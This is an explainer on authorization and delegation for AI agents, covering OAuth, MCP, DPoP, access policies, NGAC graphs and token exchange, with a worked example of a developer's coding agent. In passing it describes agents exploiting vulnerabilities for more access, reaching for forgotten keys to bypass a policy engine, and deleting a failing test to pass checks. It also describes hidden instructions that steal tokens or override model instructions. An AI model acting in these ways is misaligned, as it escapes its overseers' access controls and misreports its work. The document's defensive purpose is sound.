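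One of them is the mix-up attack. Maya's agent may deal with several authorization servers, such as her company's and those of outside tool vendors. An attacker who controls one of them can try to trick the agent into sending it a code that an honest server issued. Under the new rules, the agent records which server it sent Maya to. If the reply includes a server identifier, the agent must check that it matches the recorded server before sending the code. Servers are encouraged but not required to include the identifier, so the agent proceeds without the check if a server neither includes it nor advertises that it will. The maintainers expect to make the identifier mandatory in a later version.

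The Model Context Protocol (2026) changelog also ties an agent's client credentials to the authorization server that issued them. If the repository moves to a new authorization server, the agent cannot reuse its old credentials and has to register again.

MCP's maintainers have deprecated Dynamic Client Registration, in which a program sends its details to the authorization server and automatically receives an identifier. They prefer that the agent's developer publish a description of the agent at a web address. That address serves as the agent's identifier, and the authorization server fetches the description from it. An impostor would need control of the address to change the description.

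Control of the address doesn't prevent impersonation when the agent runs on a laptop. The browser returns the code to a program on the same machine, and a malicious program could use the real agent's identifier and wait for the code. According to the specification, the published description can't prevent this by itself. The specification requires the login page to show where the code will go and recommends an extra warning for local addresses, so the defense depends partly on Maya reading the page.

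Companies can also make this decision for Maya. An extension called Enterprise-Managed Authorization lets an organization manage access centrally through its login system, and the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog reports that it is now stable. Developers' MCP servers are already connected when they first sign in, so they skip a series of approval pages. But an administrator decides what each agent can access, and Maya may not know what that is.

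### Why keys and bearer tokens are risky for agents

Many agents skip this exchange and use a static API key. In NIST's August 2026 post, Fisher and Galluzzo object that such keys give an agent broad access to a service, with no way to narrow it. A bearer token can at least carry scopes and an expiry time, but like a key, it can be used by anyone who obtains a copy.

*CISA and NIST Issue Guidance to Protect Cloud Identity Tokens* (Mascellino, 2026) links to a case in which attackers stole an API key from METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, and used up $600,000 in AI credits without needing to break any encryption.

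Agents make leaks more likely because they carry credentials through many systems. While working on one ticket, Maya's agent contacts the bug tracker, the repository, the test system and the deployment agent, and each may keep its own logs. If a test fails, the error report may include the full request, including the token. The agent may then save that report to the ticket, where everyone in the company can read it. Fisher and Galluzzo say the risk grows with every network, tool and resource an agent uses, but they give no figures on how often agents leak credentials.

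A token can also leak through the model. The agent program can and should attach the token to a request without showing it to the model. Once a token is in the model's input, the model can repeat it in a code comment or a message to another tool, and an attacker can try to extract it with hidden instructions. Even if the token is kept out of the prompt, the model may still be able to read it if it can run commands on a machine that stores the token in a readable file.

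MCP's maintainers acknowledge in the Model Context Protocol (2026) roadmap of November 16 that existing servers "lean on pasted API keys and long-lived refresh tokens". They trace part of the problem to their own design, which assumes that a person with a browser is present to give consent. An agent working overnight in the cloud has nobody to click "Allow", and a pasted key removes the need for that step. Effort is probably another reason, since the maintainers reported in the Model Context Protocol (2026) release announcement that developers spend most of their integration time on authorization.

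### Short life and one audience

A short life limits how long a thief can use a stolen token. The sample token expires at 9:45, so it is useless to someone who copies it from a log at 9:50. A thief who gets it at 9:20 still has 25 minutes, and a program can copy a repository in seconds. A short life therefore helps most against leaks that someone discovers later, such as a token in an old log file.

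Giving access tokens a short lifetime helps much less if the agent also has a refresh token that lasts for months, because anyone who steals the refresh token can keep obtaining new access tokens. MCP requires authorization servers to rotate refresh tokens for public clients (programs that can't securely store a secret of their own, such as an app on a laptop). Each time the agent uses its refresh token, the server issues a replacement and the old one stops working. If the thief and the agent both use the same refresh token, the server can detect the reuse and cancel the access.

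Restricting a token's audience limits where it works if stolen. The deployment agent would reject the sample token because its audience is the repository, but the repository would still accept it from anyone who presented it.

### Proof of possession

Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP) addresses that last weakness by tying a token to a private key that the agent keeps. Fisher and Galluzzo recommend it for both people and programs to protect against many kinds of token theft.

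Before requesting a token, the agent creates a private and public key pair. It sends the public key to the authorization server and signs the request with the private key. The server then adds a field containing a hash of the public key to the access token. The token works only with a signature from the matching private key.

For every later request, the agent writes a short statement, called a proof, and signs it:

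```
header:   { "typ": "dpop+jwt", "alg": "ES256",
            "jwk": "the agent's public key" }

payload:  { "htm": "POST",
            "htu": "code.shop.example/mcp",
            "iat": 1778491000,
            "jti": "c20f7a",
            "ath": "hash of the access token" }

signature = Sign(private key, encode(header) + "." + encode(payload))
```

The payload contains the type of request, its destination address, the time, a serial number for this proof, and a hash of the access token. The agent sends the proof and the token together. The repository verifies the signature with the public key in the header, then checks that the key's hash matches the one in the token. It also checks that the request type, address and token match the proof, and that the proof is recent.

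A thief who finds the token in a log can't produce a new proof, because the private key never leaves the agent. Duende Software's *Proof of "Possession"*, a vendor's introduction to DPoP, describes stolen tokens as useless under DPoP, which is true if the attacker has only the token. An attacker who takes control of the agent can use the private key without extracting it, and an agent that follows an attacker's instructions will sign the harmful request itself.

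A thief might also capture a token and a fresh proof together. The proof covers the request's address and type but not its content. On many websites this would limit the thief to one kind of action, but an MCP server receives all tool calls at the same address and as the same type of request, so the thief could use a proof meant for reading a file to change one. To prevent this, the repository has to store the serial numbers of recent proofs and reject repeats.

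A service also has to turn DPoP on and keep it on. InfoQ's *Server-Side DPoP and Token Exchange in Spring Security 7* warns that applications upgrading to version 7.1 of Spring Security, a security framework for Java programs, can silently stop enforcing DPoP until their developers add a setting. The service would still accept the agent's valid tokens, so everything would appear to work, but it would also accept stolen ones. A company can catch this by regularly sending a token without a proof and confirming that the service refuses it.

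The Model Context Protocol (MCP) proposal for supporting DPoP is still unfinished. It was already in review when the maintainers published an earlier roadmap in 2026, and the November roadmap still lists finalizing it as future work. The next MCP release is due on March 30, 2027. Until then, Maya's company can use DPoP where its own systems support it, but can't expect every MCP server to do so.

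### NIST's final guidance on tokens

In the concept paper, NIST promises to apply NIST IR 8587, *Protecting Tokens and Assertions from Forgery, Theft, and Misuse*, which was then a draft (Galluzzo and Regenscheid, 2025). Public comments on the draft had closed on January 30, six days before the concept paper appeared. NIST issued the final version in September 2026 with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect US government networks. The guidance is voluntary and aimed mainly at federal agencies and their cloud providers.

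Several recommendations apply to the coding agent's token. As Mascellino reports, access and identity tokens should last no more than an hour, and services must reject expired ones. Every token must include its audience, and services must reject any that don't. Nobody should log tokens or the personal data they contain. The sample token meets the lifetime and audience rules, but an error report that copied it into Maya's ticket would break the logging rule.

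Much of the report is about the keys that authorization servers use to sign tokens, because of two past attacks. In 2020, intruders who had compromised organizations' login systems forged sign-in statements and got past multifactor authentication. In another attack, foreign hackers used a stolen signing key to forge tokens and took more than 60,000 emails from one government agency. The remedies above would have done little against these attacks, because someone who can sign tokens can choose any audience, issue a new token every hour, and bind each token to their own key.

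The report therefore sets rules for signing keys that depend on how much harm a breach of the system could do:

| System | Replace signing keys | Where to keep and use them |
|---|---|---|
| High impact | At least every 90 days | Hardware-backed or isolated storage; sign only in an isolated environment |
| Moderate impact | Within a year | Hardware-backed or isolated storage |
| Low impact | Within a year | No such storage rule |

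Each key should also work only within the narrowest sensible boundary, so that one stolen key doesn't open every system.

Cloud providers protect the signing keys and issue tokens securely, while their customers configure the services, set access policies and review permissions, according to Pogorelec (2026) in *NIST and CISA finalize playbook to stop token theft and forgery*. If Maya's company rents its login system, the provider looks after the keys, but the company still has to decide whether the coding agent needs a token that can change code.

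The final report notes that AI agents increasingly use signed tokens, and its advice covers those tokens. But it deals mainly with tokens that an issuer signs with a private key and services check with a public one, so it largely leaves out the pasted API keys that MCP's maintainers worry about. It also leaves out the wider risks of giving agents access, for which NIST and CISA are still writing guidelines.

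## Deciding what an agent may do

The coding agent now has a token that lets it read code in the company's repository and propose changes. To apply least privilege, Maya's company would have to know which files the agent needs for the ticket, but at 9:15 nobody knows that. The fault might be in the checkout page, a pricing library that another team owns, or a settings file that lists the valid discount codes.

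Booth and colleagues ask how much access a company should grant an agent when nobody can fully predict its actions at deployment. With too much access, a mistake or an attack can do more damage, but with too little, the agent stops halfway or looks for another way to get access. In NIST's August post, Fisher and Galluzzo warn that even an agent with strictly limited access may exploit a software vulnerability to get more.

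### Why roles and scopes give too much

Most companies grant access by role. An administrator decides what a "developer" needs, and everyone on the team gets all of it. The role has to cover everything the developers do in a year, including one-off jobs, so it grants more access than any single ticket requires. It also tends to grow, because people ask for permissions they lack and rarely give any up. A human developer leaves most of this access unused, but an agent that tries many routes to its goal may use any of it.

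OAuth scopes are too coarse in a different way. A scope is a fixed label, so `repo:propose` can't specify a branch or a file. Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell point out in *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests* that a scope is good enough for reading someone's profile but can't express permission to transfer 45 euros to one particular merchant. If the company defined a scope for every case, it would need 30,000 of them to cover 200 repositories with 50 branches each and three kinds of action, and it would have to keep updating them because developers create and delete branches every day.

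### Requesting one repository and one branch

Rich Authorization Requests (RAR), the OAuth extension that Lodderstedt and his co-authors specify, let a program describe the access it wants in a structured form. When the coding agent sends Maya to the login page, it could include this description, with the web address shortened:

```
"authorization_details": [
  {
    "type": "code_repository",
    "locations": ["code.shop.example/mcp"],
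    "identifier": "storefront",
    "branch": "fix-discount-code",
    "actions": ["read", "commit"]
  }
]
```

A branch is a separate line of work where a developer can change code without affecting the version customers use. The agent is requesting permission to read and save changes on one branch of one repository.

The authorization server uses the `type` field to select a definition, which determines what the other fields may contain. RAR supplies some common fields, including `locations`, `identifier` and `actions`, but the company would have to add `branch` itself. The server must reject any field that isn't in the definition, so an agent that misspells `branch` gets an error instead of access to every branch.

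The login page then shows Maya these details, and she can approve all or part of them. The server can put what she approved into the token, and the repository enforces it. A definition may also let Maya fill in a detail the agent left blank, such as the branch.

A single description covers every combination of the values it lists. Suppose the agent needs to read the main branch, which holds the live version, and commit to the new one. If it lists both branches and both actions in one description, and the company's definition treats branches like the common fields, the agent receives four permissions, including an unintended one to commit directly to the main branch. The agent should send two separate descriptions instead.

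Each service defines its own types, so the bug tracker and the repository will probably describe access differently. Lodderstedt and colleagues acknowledge that this rules out a standard way to compare two requests. For example, permission to write may include permission to read in one service but not in another. The authorization server therefore needs rules specific to each type to tell whether a new request exceeds what Maya already approved.

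RAR also gives an agent no standard way to find out what a valid request looks like. Zehavi (2026), in *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling*, proposes that servers publish machine-readable descriptions of the authorization details types they support. A service that refuses a request could also reply with the details of the missing authorization. The proposal was still a draft in June 2026.

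Better tooling could reduce these practical problems. The harder problem is that somebody still has to choose the narrow permission, and in this case the agent chose it before reading any code.

### Granting access when the need appears

Just-in-time access postpones that choice. The agent starts with few permissions and requests temporary additions when it needs them. The company can judge each request with the facts available then, instead of predicting what the whole job will require.

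Suppose a failed test shows that the fault is in the pricing library. The agent asks for thirty minutes of read access to the library. A rule could approve this automatically, since every developer at the company can already read that code. A request to change the library might go to the team that owns it.

*Comments on Concept Paper* (2026), from Spruce Systems (SpruceID), recommends much the same arrangement. The agent keeps a lasting identity, but its permissions last for one task or session. Requests for more permissions go to a person, or to another agent that a person has authorized to approve them. Each request must make sense to a reviewer who has not followed the work. "More access needed for ticket" would not be enough, but a request that identified the ticket, the library, the failing test and the time required probably would be.

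But the reviewer reads the agent's own explanation, and a mistaken or manipulated agent can write a convincing one. The grants also have to expire, because if the agent can still read the pricing library in August, permissions approved one at a time will add up to the same oversized role. Fisher and Galluzzo note that just-in-time access is far from universal, even though many organizations have adopted other parts of modern access control.

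SpruceID also suggests writing access policies in a language that software can analyze mathematically, such as Cedar. A checking tool could then prove that the policy allows no request by the coding agent to change the payroll code. The company could set this limit without having to predict what the agent will do.

This seems the most promising answer to Booth and colleagues' question, although SpruceID builds products of this kind and reports no trial with agents. The proof covers only the policy as written. If someone saves a payroll script in the storefront repository, the agent can edit it even though the proof remains valid.

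### Consulting a policy engine at each action

A token issued at 9:15 contains no information about what happens at 9:40. To use current information, the repository can query a separate policy engine, called a policy decision point, before each action. The policy enforcement point then allows or blocks the request based on the engine's decision.

Gazitt, Brossard and Tulshibagwale (2026), in *Authorization API 1.0*, define a standard way for the two to communicate. The specification comes from the OpenID Foundation's AuthZEN group and became final in January 2026. Before the coding agent saves a change, the repository might send the engine this:

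```
{
  "subject":  { "type": "agent", "id": "coding-agent/7f3a",
                "properties": { "acting_for": "maya" } },
  "action":   { "name": "commit" },
  "resource": { "type": "branch",
                "id": "storefront/fix-discount-code" },
  "context":  { "time": "2026-05-11T09:31Z", "ticket": "4812" }
}
```

The engine returns `"decision": true` or `"decision": false`. It may add a reason, or a requirement that the user first sign in by a stronger method. When the company changes a rule in the engine, the change can apply to the agent's next action in every connected service without anyone issuing new tokens. Before deploying the agent, an administrator could also use the interface's search functions to list every branch it would be able to change.

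AuthZEN standardizes the exchange but leaves the policy language and any record of past requests to each engine. Two engines that follow the specification can therefore return opposite answers to the same request. Many engines also store no data of their own and rely on the repository to send every relevant fact. If the repository leaves out the ticket number, the engine can't apply a rule that depends on it.

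The check should also be out of the model's control. *Four security principles for agentic AI systems*, which summarizes Amazon Web Services' (AWS) response to CAISI, calls this the most important architectural principle for agents. A developer can instruct a model to commit to only one branch, but an attacker's hidden text may override that instruction. If the repository blocks commits to other branches, the agent can't make them, whatever the model outputs. AWS sells a gateway that performs such checks, including on individual values in a tool call.

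### Zero trust and the cost of checking every request

Checking each action is close to zero trust, which Booth and colleagues want to apply to agents. Rose, Borchert and colleagues (2020), in *Zero Trust Architecture*, define zero trust as a set of ideas for making accurate "least privilege per-request access decisions" on a network that the organization treats as already compromised. They compare the older approach to an airport, where passengers go through one security checkpoint and everyone in the boarding area is then trusted. Zero trust makes the boarding area as small as possible by moving the checkpoint close to each resource.

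The definition refers to requests, but one of the seven principles grants access per session and allows the last check to have been "sometime recently". The difference is small for Maya, who might open a dozen files in a session. An agent can make thousands of requests in one session, so checking only at the start would leave nearly all of its work unchecked. Another principle partly addresses this by requiring new checks during a session, for instance after a set time or when the agent requests a new resource.

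Suppose the coding agent makes 5,000 requests while working on the ticket and each decision takes 60 milliseconds. The checks add five minutes. If forty agents do the same, the engine has to make 200,000 decisions. Rose and colleagues warn that a slow or unreachable decision system can hold up the whole business, so its capacity must be able to grow with demand.

The repository could store and reuse recent decisions, but then a permission that an administrator withdraws would keep working until the stored decision expired. One reasonable compromise would be to reuse decisions about ordinary reads for a few minutes and make a new decision for every commit and deployment.

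Checking every request afresh can still miss a pattern across requests. Rose and colleagues give the example of a personnel officer who normally opens 20 to 30 employee records a day and suddenly opens more than 100. A system that evaluates each request alone approves them all, while one that also uses recent history can send an alert.

Past behavior is a weaker guide for agents. The coding agent may read twelve files for one ticket and 3,000 for the next, because the second ticket involves renaming a function that appears everywhere. An alarm set at 100 files would go off so often that people would soon ignore it. Comparing the agent's behavior with its task might work better. For example, a ticket about discount codes gives the agent no reason to open any personnel records.

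NIST has since worked with 24 collaborators to build 19 example zero trust systems from commercial technology, designed for a hybrid workforce and business partners. The approach is therefore practical for people, and the project in the concept paper could test whether it also works at the speed at which agents act.

### How Next Generation Access Control works

Zero trust mostly covers when and where to check access. For the access rules themselves, the concept paper lists Next Generation Access Control (NGAC), which Booth and colleagues consider suitable for agents because it supports least privilege, delegation, and policies that change in response to events.

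NIST is not neutral about the standard, because it led the work on it and developed the open-source version described in its *Policy Machine and Next Generation Access Control*. The first part of the standard appeared in 2013. Joshua Roberts, one of the concept paper's four authors, also gave the *NIST NGAC Presentation* with David Ferraiolo.

NGAC stores policy as a graph, which is a set of points joined by links. Users are on one side and objects, such as files, on the other. Containers called attributes hold users or objects. A user container might represent a team, and an object container might represent a folder or a level of secrecy. Containers can sit inside larger ones. Policy classes are at the top and group related rules, such as those about privacy.

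A link called an assignment places something in a container. An association connects a user container to an object container and lists rights, such as read and write. NIST's Special Publication 800-178, which compares NGAC with an older standard, explains how the system derives a user's rights from these links:

```
User u has right r on object o if and only if,
for every policy class P that contains o,
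there is an association (A, R, T) such that
    u is in A,   r is in R,   o is in T,   and T is in P.
```

This condition must hold for every policy class that covers a file, so placing the file under a second class adds another requirement for access.

Administrators can also write prohibitions, which override any right the graph grants. A prohibition can apply to one user, to everyone in a container, or to one running process. It can cover what is inside a container or everything outside it. In NIST's example, tax auditors can edit all tax returns except their own.

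The event-driven part consists of obligations, which are rules of the form "when this happens, do that". When a process successfully performs an operation that matches an obligation's condition, the system immediately changes the graph as the obligation specifies. For example, an obligation might bar anyone who has read one client's files from reading a competitor's.

### Maya's agent in a small graph

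Suppose the company registers the coding agent as a user and each running copy as a process. It could instead treat the agent as one of Maya's processes, but the agent would then have all of her attributes. How to combine her rights with the agent's is a separate problem.

The storefront repository contains the checkout code and a file called `failed-orders.csv`, which lists real customers whose discount codes didn't work. The second file is therefore in two containers, and each container belongs to a different policy class:

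```
ASSIGNMENTS
coding-agent       ->  Code fixers
coding-agent       ->  Data readers
checkout.js        ->  Storefront files
failed-orders.csv  ->  Storefront files
failed-orders.csv  ->  Customer data
Storefront files   ->  [policy class: Code access]
Customer data      ->  [policy class: Privacy]

ASSOCIATIONS
Code fixers   --{read, write}-->  Storefront files
Data readers  --{read}--------->  Customer data

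OBLIGATION
when  a process reads anything in Customer data
do    forbid that process to write outside Customer data
```

NGAC also requires links from the user containers to the policy classes, but they do not affect the result. The obligation follows one of NIST's examples, where it is meant to stop a process from copying secret material into a file that more people can read.

Copy 7f3a of the agent now makes four requests:

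| Time | Request | Code access | Privacy | Prohibition | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9:31 | Write `checkout.js` | Allows it | Doesn't apply | None | Granted |
| 9:36 | Write `failed-orders.csv` | Allows it | Allows only reading | None | Refused |
| 9:38 | Read `failed-orders.csv` | Allows it | Allows it | None | Granted, and triggers the obligation |
| 9:44 | Write `checkout.js` | Allows it | Doesn't apply | Blocks it | Refused |

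Booth and colleagues ask whether policies can update when an agent's context changes. Next Generation Access Control (NGAC) can do this, at least for events that an administrator anticipated and wrote a rule for. An agent could then make the same request at 9:31 and 9:44 and get opposite results, although no administrator changed anything in between.

The refusal at 9:44 also stops the agent from saving Maya's bug fix, because the agent read the orders to reproduce the bug. NGAC tracks which process has read the file but can't distinguish a customer's name from a corrected line of code. A new copy of the agent that hasn't read the file could write the fix, but it would need a message from the first copy explaining what it found, and that message might contain customer names. NGAC blocks the message if the company has included the message channel in the graph as an object outside the customer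 data. If the channel isn't in the graph, the names can leak through it.

The model creates a similar problem, because the agent program has to send it the orders to use them, and the model may run on a vendor's computers. If the graph treats sending them as writing outside the customer data, the agent can't continue. The company would have to let the vendor receive customer data and set up the graph accordingly, or keep such files away from the agent.

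The obligation also applies only when the agent reads the orders through the enforcement point. If the agent instead opens a copy on Maya's laptop, nothing triggers the rule.

### When the combined answer is more sensitive

Booth and colleagues also ask what happens when an agent gains new tools and combines data from several sources. An organization would need to know how sensitive the combined data is and whether the user is allowed to see it.

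Suppose Maya asks the agent which customers the discount bug affected. She may read the order records, which show order numbers and discount codes but no names, and the list of partner organizations that hand out the codes. She may also read the delivery list, which matches order numbers to names. One of the partners is a cancer clinic that gives its code only to patients. By joining the three sources, the agent produces a list of the names of people who are probably being treated for cancer, and Maya has no right to see that list.

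An employee could always have combined sources by hand, but an agent may do it in seconds as a side effect of answering a harmless question. Nobody can review all the combinations in advance, since even 100 sources form 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three.

None of the standards the concept paper lists settles the question. SPIFFE and OpenID Connect establish who is involved, and SCIM manages accounts. OAuth limits what an agent may do at each service, but the order system has no record of what the agent has read in the delivery system. The Model Context Protocol connects the agent to all three sources but has no rule for what the agent may combine. AuthZEN, which isn't on the paper's list, lets a service submit many requests at once, but Gazitt and colleagues specify that the engine evaluates each one independently. Zero trust monitoring might not help either, because the three reads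 would look ordinary.

NGAC comes closest, because an obligation could block the delivery list for any process that has read both the order records and the partner list. But somebody has to recognize that combination as dangerous before the agent uses it. The rule would also block the agent even if Maya only wanted to know how many deliveries the bug had delayed. If two agents each read part of the data and exchange notes, the rule works only if it also covers their messages.

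None of the three sources reveals anyone's illness on its own, so a simpler rule that gave the combined answer the same protection as its most sensitive source would not protect it enough.

Narrow grants for each task reduce the problem. An agent with access to five sources can form only ten pairs, which a person could review. The company could also check the finished answer before Maya sees it, although the checker would have to understand what the answer reveals.

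### Reach and conduct

The reader who objected that permissions control an agent's reach but not its conduct was right about the bad bug fix, but finer permissions can control some conduct too. For example, a company can permit an agent to pay one merchant 45 euros instead of permitting it to "make payments" and leaving the amount to the agent. Similarly, a gateway that inspects the values in each tool call could let the coding agent delete three files but not three hundred.

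Access rules have limits. The repository could require the tests to pass before it accepts a change, but the agent could then meet that requirement by deleting the failing test. The company could stop the agent from editing tests, but a proper fix often needs a new one. No access rule can specify that the discount must be calculated correctly, so someone has to review the code.

Rose and colleagues note that an attacker with a personnel officer's credentials and computer may still be able to open the employee database, however well the organization has implemented zero trust. Companies also rely on employees to notice when something seems wrong and ask. AWS's specialists warn that agents may not recognize situations that a person would find ambiguous, or understand unwritten limits. Another reader of NIST's post described how an agent may switch tools, pass work to another agent and turn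 to new data, with valid permission at every step, and end up doing something its user never intended.

An agent that finds a forgotten key can bypass the policy engine, so least privilege requires removing leftover keys as well as writing narrow rules.

AWS's specialists would base an agent's freedom on its record. At first, a person makes the final decision on any action with serious consequences. The company records what the agent recommended, what the person decided and the outcome. If the agent does well at one kind of operation, the company can move from approving that operation in advance to reviewing it afterward, and eventually let the agent perform it alone. Some limits are permanent because the possible harm is too great.

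This approach adjusts least privilege based on experience, which suits an agent whose needs nobody can predict. It requires patience, and an agent's record of good checkout repairs is little evidence that it will handle database changes well. The record may also no longer apply after the vendor updates the model.

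## Acting on a person's behalf and passing authority on

Once the tests pass, the coding agent asks the deployment agent to put the fix on the live servers. Maya has never contacted the deployment agent, so unless the request includes some proof, the deployment agent must rely on the coding agent's claim that she wants this. Booth and colleagues ask how organizations should handle such "on behalf of" cases. Their plan to link agents to specific users would have to cover them.

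### Impersonation and delegation

*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, distinguishes impersonation from delegation. A service cannot tell an agent impersonating Maya from Maya, but under delegation it can identify both the agent and the person the agent represents.

The company could limit an impersonating agent to one repository, ten minutes or a single use. The agent could then do less damage than one with broad delegated access, but the log would still attribute the agent's actions to Maya.

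AI agents already log in as people to do sensitive work, according to the OpenID Foundation's *Response to NIST Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (2026), which answered CAISI's call. The foundation maintains the OpenID Connect standard. Members of its community group on AI and identity describe private equity firms whose AI assistants log in as partners to study possible acquisitions, and insurers whose agents decide claims while logged in as human adjusters. The members don't name the firms or say how many do this.

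Delegation also lets a company block one party's access without blocking the other's. If the coding agent misbehaves, the repository can refuse its requests while Maya keeps working.

### Combining three sets of permissions

When a service knows both parties, it can check the permissions of both. A cautious rule is that the agent may do only what Maya may do, what the agent itself may do, and what the current task allows. In mathematical terms, its authority is the intersection of three sets:

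```
Maya   = { read storefront, change checkout, request deployment,
           change search page, edit discount settings }

Agent  = { read storefront, change checkout, request deployment,
           change search page, change payment module }

Task   = { read storefront, change checkout, request deployment,
           edit discount settings, change payment module }

Maya ∩ Agent ∩ Task
       = { read storefront, change checkout, request deployment }
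```

Each set excludes something that the other two would permit. Maya and the agent may both change the search page, but they have no reason to when the ticket is about discount codes. The agent may change the payment module because the payments team also uses the agent, but Maya may not, and she should not gain that right by asking an agent. Maya may edit the discount settings, but the company does not let agents edit them. If the fault is there, she has to fix it herself.

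The OpenID Foundation comes close to stating this rule when it recommends that agents further down a chain never have broader authority than the party that called them, but Booth and colleagues do not state it.

The rule causes problems when a company uses an agent to do something the agent's users aren't allowed to do themselves. Suppose developers can deploy only through a deployment agent, which runs its own checks first. Maya's permissions and the agent's then don't overlap, so a strict intersection would block every deployment.

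The company could let the deployment agent ignore its caller's permissions, but then anyone who can send it a message can deploy. This is the confused deputy problem, in which a program uses its own authority to do something its caller had no right to do. A better solution is to give Maya a right to deploy the storefront only through the deployment agent. A colleague without that right cannot deploy the storefront through the agent.

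### Exchanging one token for another

The coding agent's token from 9:15 works only at the repository. To contact the deployment agent, the coding agent needs another token, which it can get through OAuth token exchange, published as RFC 8693. At 9:42 it authenticates to the company's authorization server and sends this request, with the long standard identifiers shortened:

```
grant_type         = token-exchange
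subject_token      = the ID token from Maya's sign-in
subject_token_type = id_token
actor_token        = the coding agent's own signed token
actor_token_type   = jwt
audience           = deploy.shop.example
scope              = deploy:request
```

The subject token represents the person on whose behalf the agent is asking, and the actor token represents the party that will act. The server has to validate both. It then applies the company's policy, which is the natural place to calculate the intersection, because this server knows Maya, the agent and the request. If the policy allows the request, the server issues a new token:

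```
{
  "iss": "login.shop.example",
  "sub": "maya",
  "aud": "deploy.shop.example",
  "scope": "deploy:request",
  "iat": 1778492520,
  "exp": 1778492820,
  "act": { "sub": "coding-agent" },
  "may_act": { "sub": "deployment-agent" }
}
```

Maya is the token's subject, and the `act` field identifies the coding agent as the actor. The token is valid from 9:42 to 9:47. The `may_act` field identifies the deployment agent as the one that may act for Maya next, so the server can refuse if another program tries to exchange the token.

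The actor token is optional, and an agent that omits it is requesting impersonation. The new token then names only Maya as the party behind the request. Even when an agent sends an actor token, Jones and colleagues let the server decide whether the new token names both parties. A company can therefore follow the standard fully and still have agents that impersonate people.

### Adding the deployment agent

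The deployment agent checks the token, runs its own tests and then has to contact the live servers. At 9:43 it makes its own exchange, with the token it has just received as the subject token and its own credential as the actor token. The result is:

```
{
  "iss": "login.shop.example",
  "sub": "maya",
  "aud": "live.shop.example",
  "scope": "deploy:storefront",
  "iat": 1778492580,
  "exp": 1778492880,
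  "act": {
    "sub": "deployment-agent",
    "act": { "sub": "coding-agent" }
  }
}
```

The outer `act` field identifies the current actor, and the one nested inside it identifies the previous actor. A third agent would add another layer, and the earliest actor is always the innermost. An investigator can tell from this single token that the deployment agent acted for Maya at the coding agent's request.

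The live servers can read it too, but they are not allowed to use all of it. Jones and colleagues require a service to base access decisions only on the token's top-level fields and the current actor, and they call earlier actors "informational only". If the company discovers at 9:44 that someone has tampered with the coding agent, the live servers still cannot reject the token under the standard on the grounds that it names the coding agent as an earlier actor.

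The authorization server could have stopped the chain a step earlier by refusing the deployment agent's token exchange, because the token that agent presented still named the coding agent as the current actor. In a chain of five agents, though, that check would cover only the most recent one, so the nested record is more useful for investigations than for access control.

Token exchange leaves a record of the original chain if the server includes nested actors, but not otherwise. Prakash (2026) therefore goes too far in *AIP* by writing that it leaves no record at all.

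### Why longer chains are hard

Maya asked for a bug fix. The deployment agent received a request to deploy a particular build, and the live servers received a set of files. Every message was authentic, but none shows whether this build is what Maya wanted. A survey, *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), calls this the transitive delegation problem: the final action is authenticated but no longer connected to what the person originally authorized. The OpenID Foundation describes a case with even less information, in which a request passes from a person through three agents to an outside service that may receive only the last agent's name.

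Authority can also grow as one agent passes it to another. The remedy is attenuation, the rule that authority may shrink but never grow when it is passed on. Whatever the second agent may do for the first must be a subset of what the first may do. In the survey's example, an agent given the subtask of summarizing documents should not inherit permission to change them.

Token exchange does not enforce attenuation. Jones and colleagues suggest using scopes to limit abuse but let the authorization server decide what each new token permits, so a badly configured server could issue a broader token than the one it received. *Bounded Agents* (2026) notes that recording a chain is not the same as attenuating it. As with Rich Authorization Requests, even a carefully configured server has to be told whether `deploy:storefront` is narrower than `deploy:request`.

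More problems appear when a delegation chain crosses into another company, whose authorization server may have no account for Maya, no entry for the coding agent and different names for every permission. The two companies may later disagree about whether the first one approved the handover. *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) points out that if only the receiving agent signs the record of a handover, an attacker who steals that agent's key can invent a sender, so the sending side has to sign too.

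Token exchange also makes revocation harder. Jones and colleagues describe an exchange as a one-time event that creates no tight link between the old token and the new one. If Maya notices a mistake at 9:44 and withdraws the coding agent's access, the deployment agent's token still works until 9:48, which is long enough to deploy the wrong build. Many tokens last far longer. Members of the OpenID Foundation's group have seen companies store tokens with four-month lifetimes for their agents. A company can build a system that passes revocations down the chain, but the standard does not supply one.

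### Transaction Tokens within one company

*Transaction Tokens* (Tulshibagwale, Fletcher and Kasselman, 2026) addresses the lost context with signed tokens, each of which describes one job and accompanies it through all the services that work on it. A transaction token should last minutes at most.

Maya's company would run a single transaction token service. When the deployment agent's public entry point receives the coding agent's access token, it sends that token to the service along with details of the request. The service returns a transaction token that identifies Maya, the program that asked for the token and the purpose of the job. It can also include details that must not change along the way:

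```
"scope": "deploy.storefront",
"tctx": { "action": "deploy", "build": "8c1f", "ticket": "4812" }
```

Each internal program checks the signature and passes the token on unchanged. If an attacker takes over a program in the middle and substitutes a different build, the next program can detect that the build does not match the token. The separate access token stays at the entry point, so the attacker can't steal it from the internal programs.

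In NIST's August post, Fisher and Galluzzo mention Transaction Tokens as a way to help ensure that authority shrinks as agents delegate it. In the ordinary flow, it shrinks only once, when the service issues the token. Every program then receives the same token, even if it needs only a small part of the authority. This suits a fixed sequence of services better than a group of agents that decide each step as they go, because somebody has to know the build number before the token can include it.

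Tulshibagwale and colleagues also acknowledge that a thief can reuse a stolen transaction token until it expires. A program can prevent this by recording the ID of every transaction it processes, but that is difficult if twenty copies of the program run without shared memory.

Transaction tokens are valid only within what the draft calls a trust domain, a group of systems under common security controls. Systems outside the domain must reject them.

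### The Identity Assertion grant for outside services

Suppose Maya's company pays an outside firm to test its website in different browsers, and the coding agent needs access to that service. Employees already sign in to it with their company login. *Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant* (Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell, 2026) uses the service's existing trust in the company login.

Maya signs in through her company's login system, and the coding agent receives an ID token. The agent sends the token back to the login system and requests a grant addressed to the testing firm. The login system checks the company's policy and issues a signed grant that names Maya, the agent's client identifier at the testing firm and the permissions. The agent presents this grant to the testing firm's authorization server, which can reduce the permissions or reject the request. If it accepts the grant,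 it issues its own access token. Maya sees no approval page at the testing firm because her company has approved the access on her behalf.

The grant works well between two companies, but Parecki and colleagues forbid an agent to reuse it at another firm's authorization server. If the testing firm's agent needs to contact a third company, it has to obtain a new grant from a login system that the third company trusts, or use some other method.

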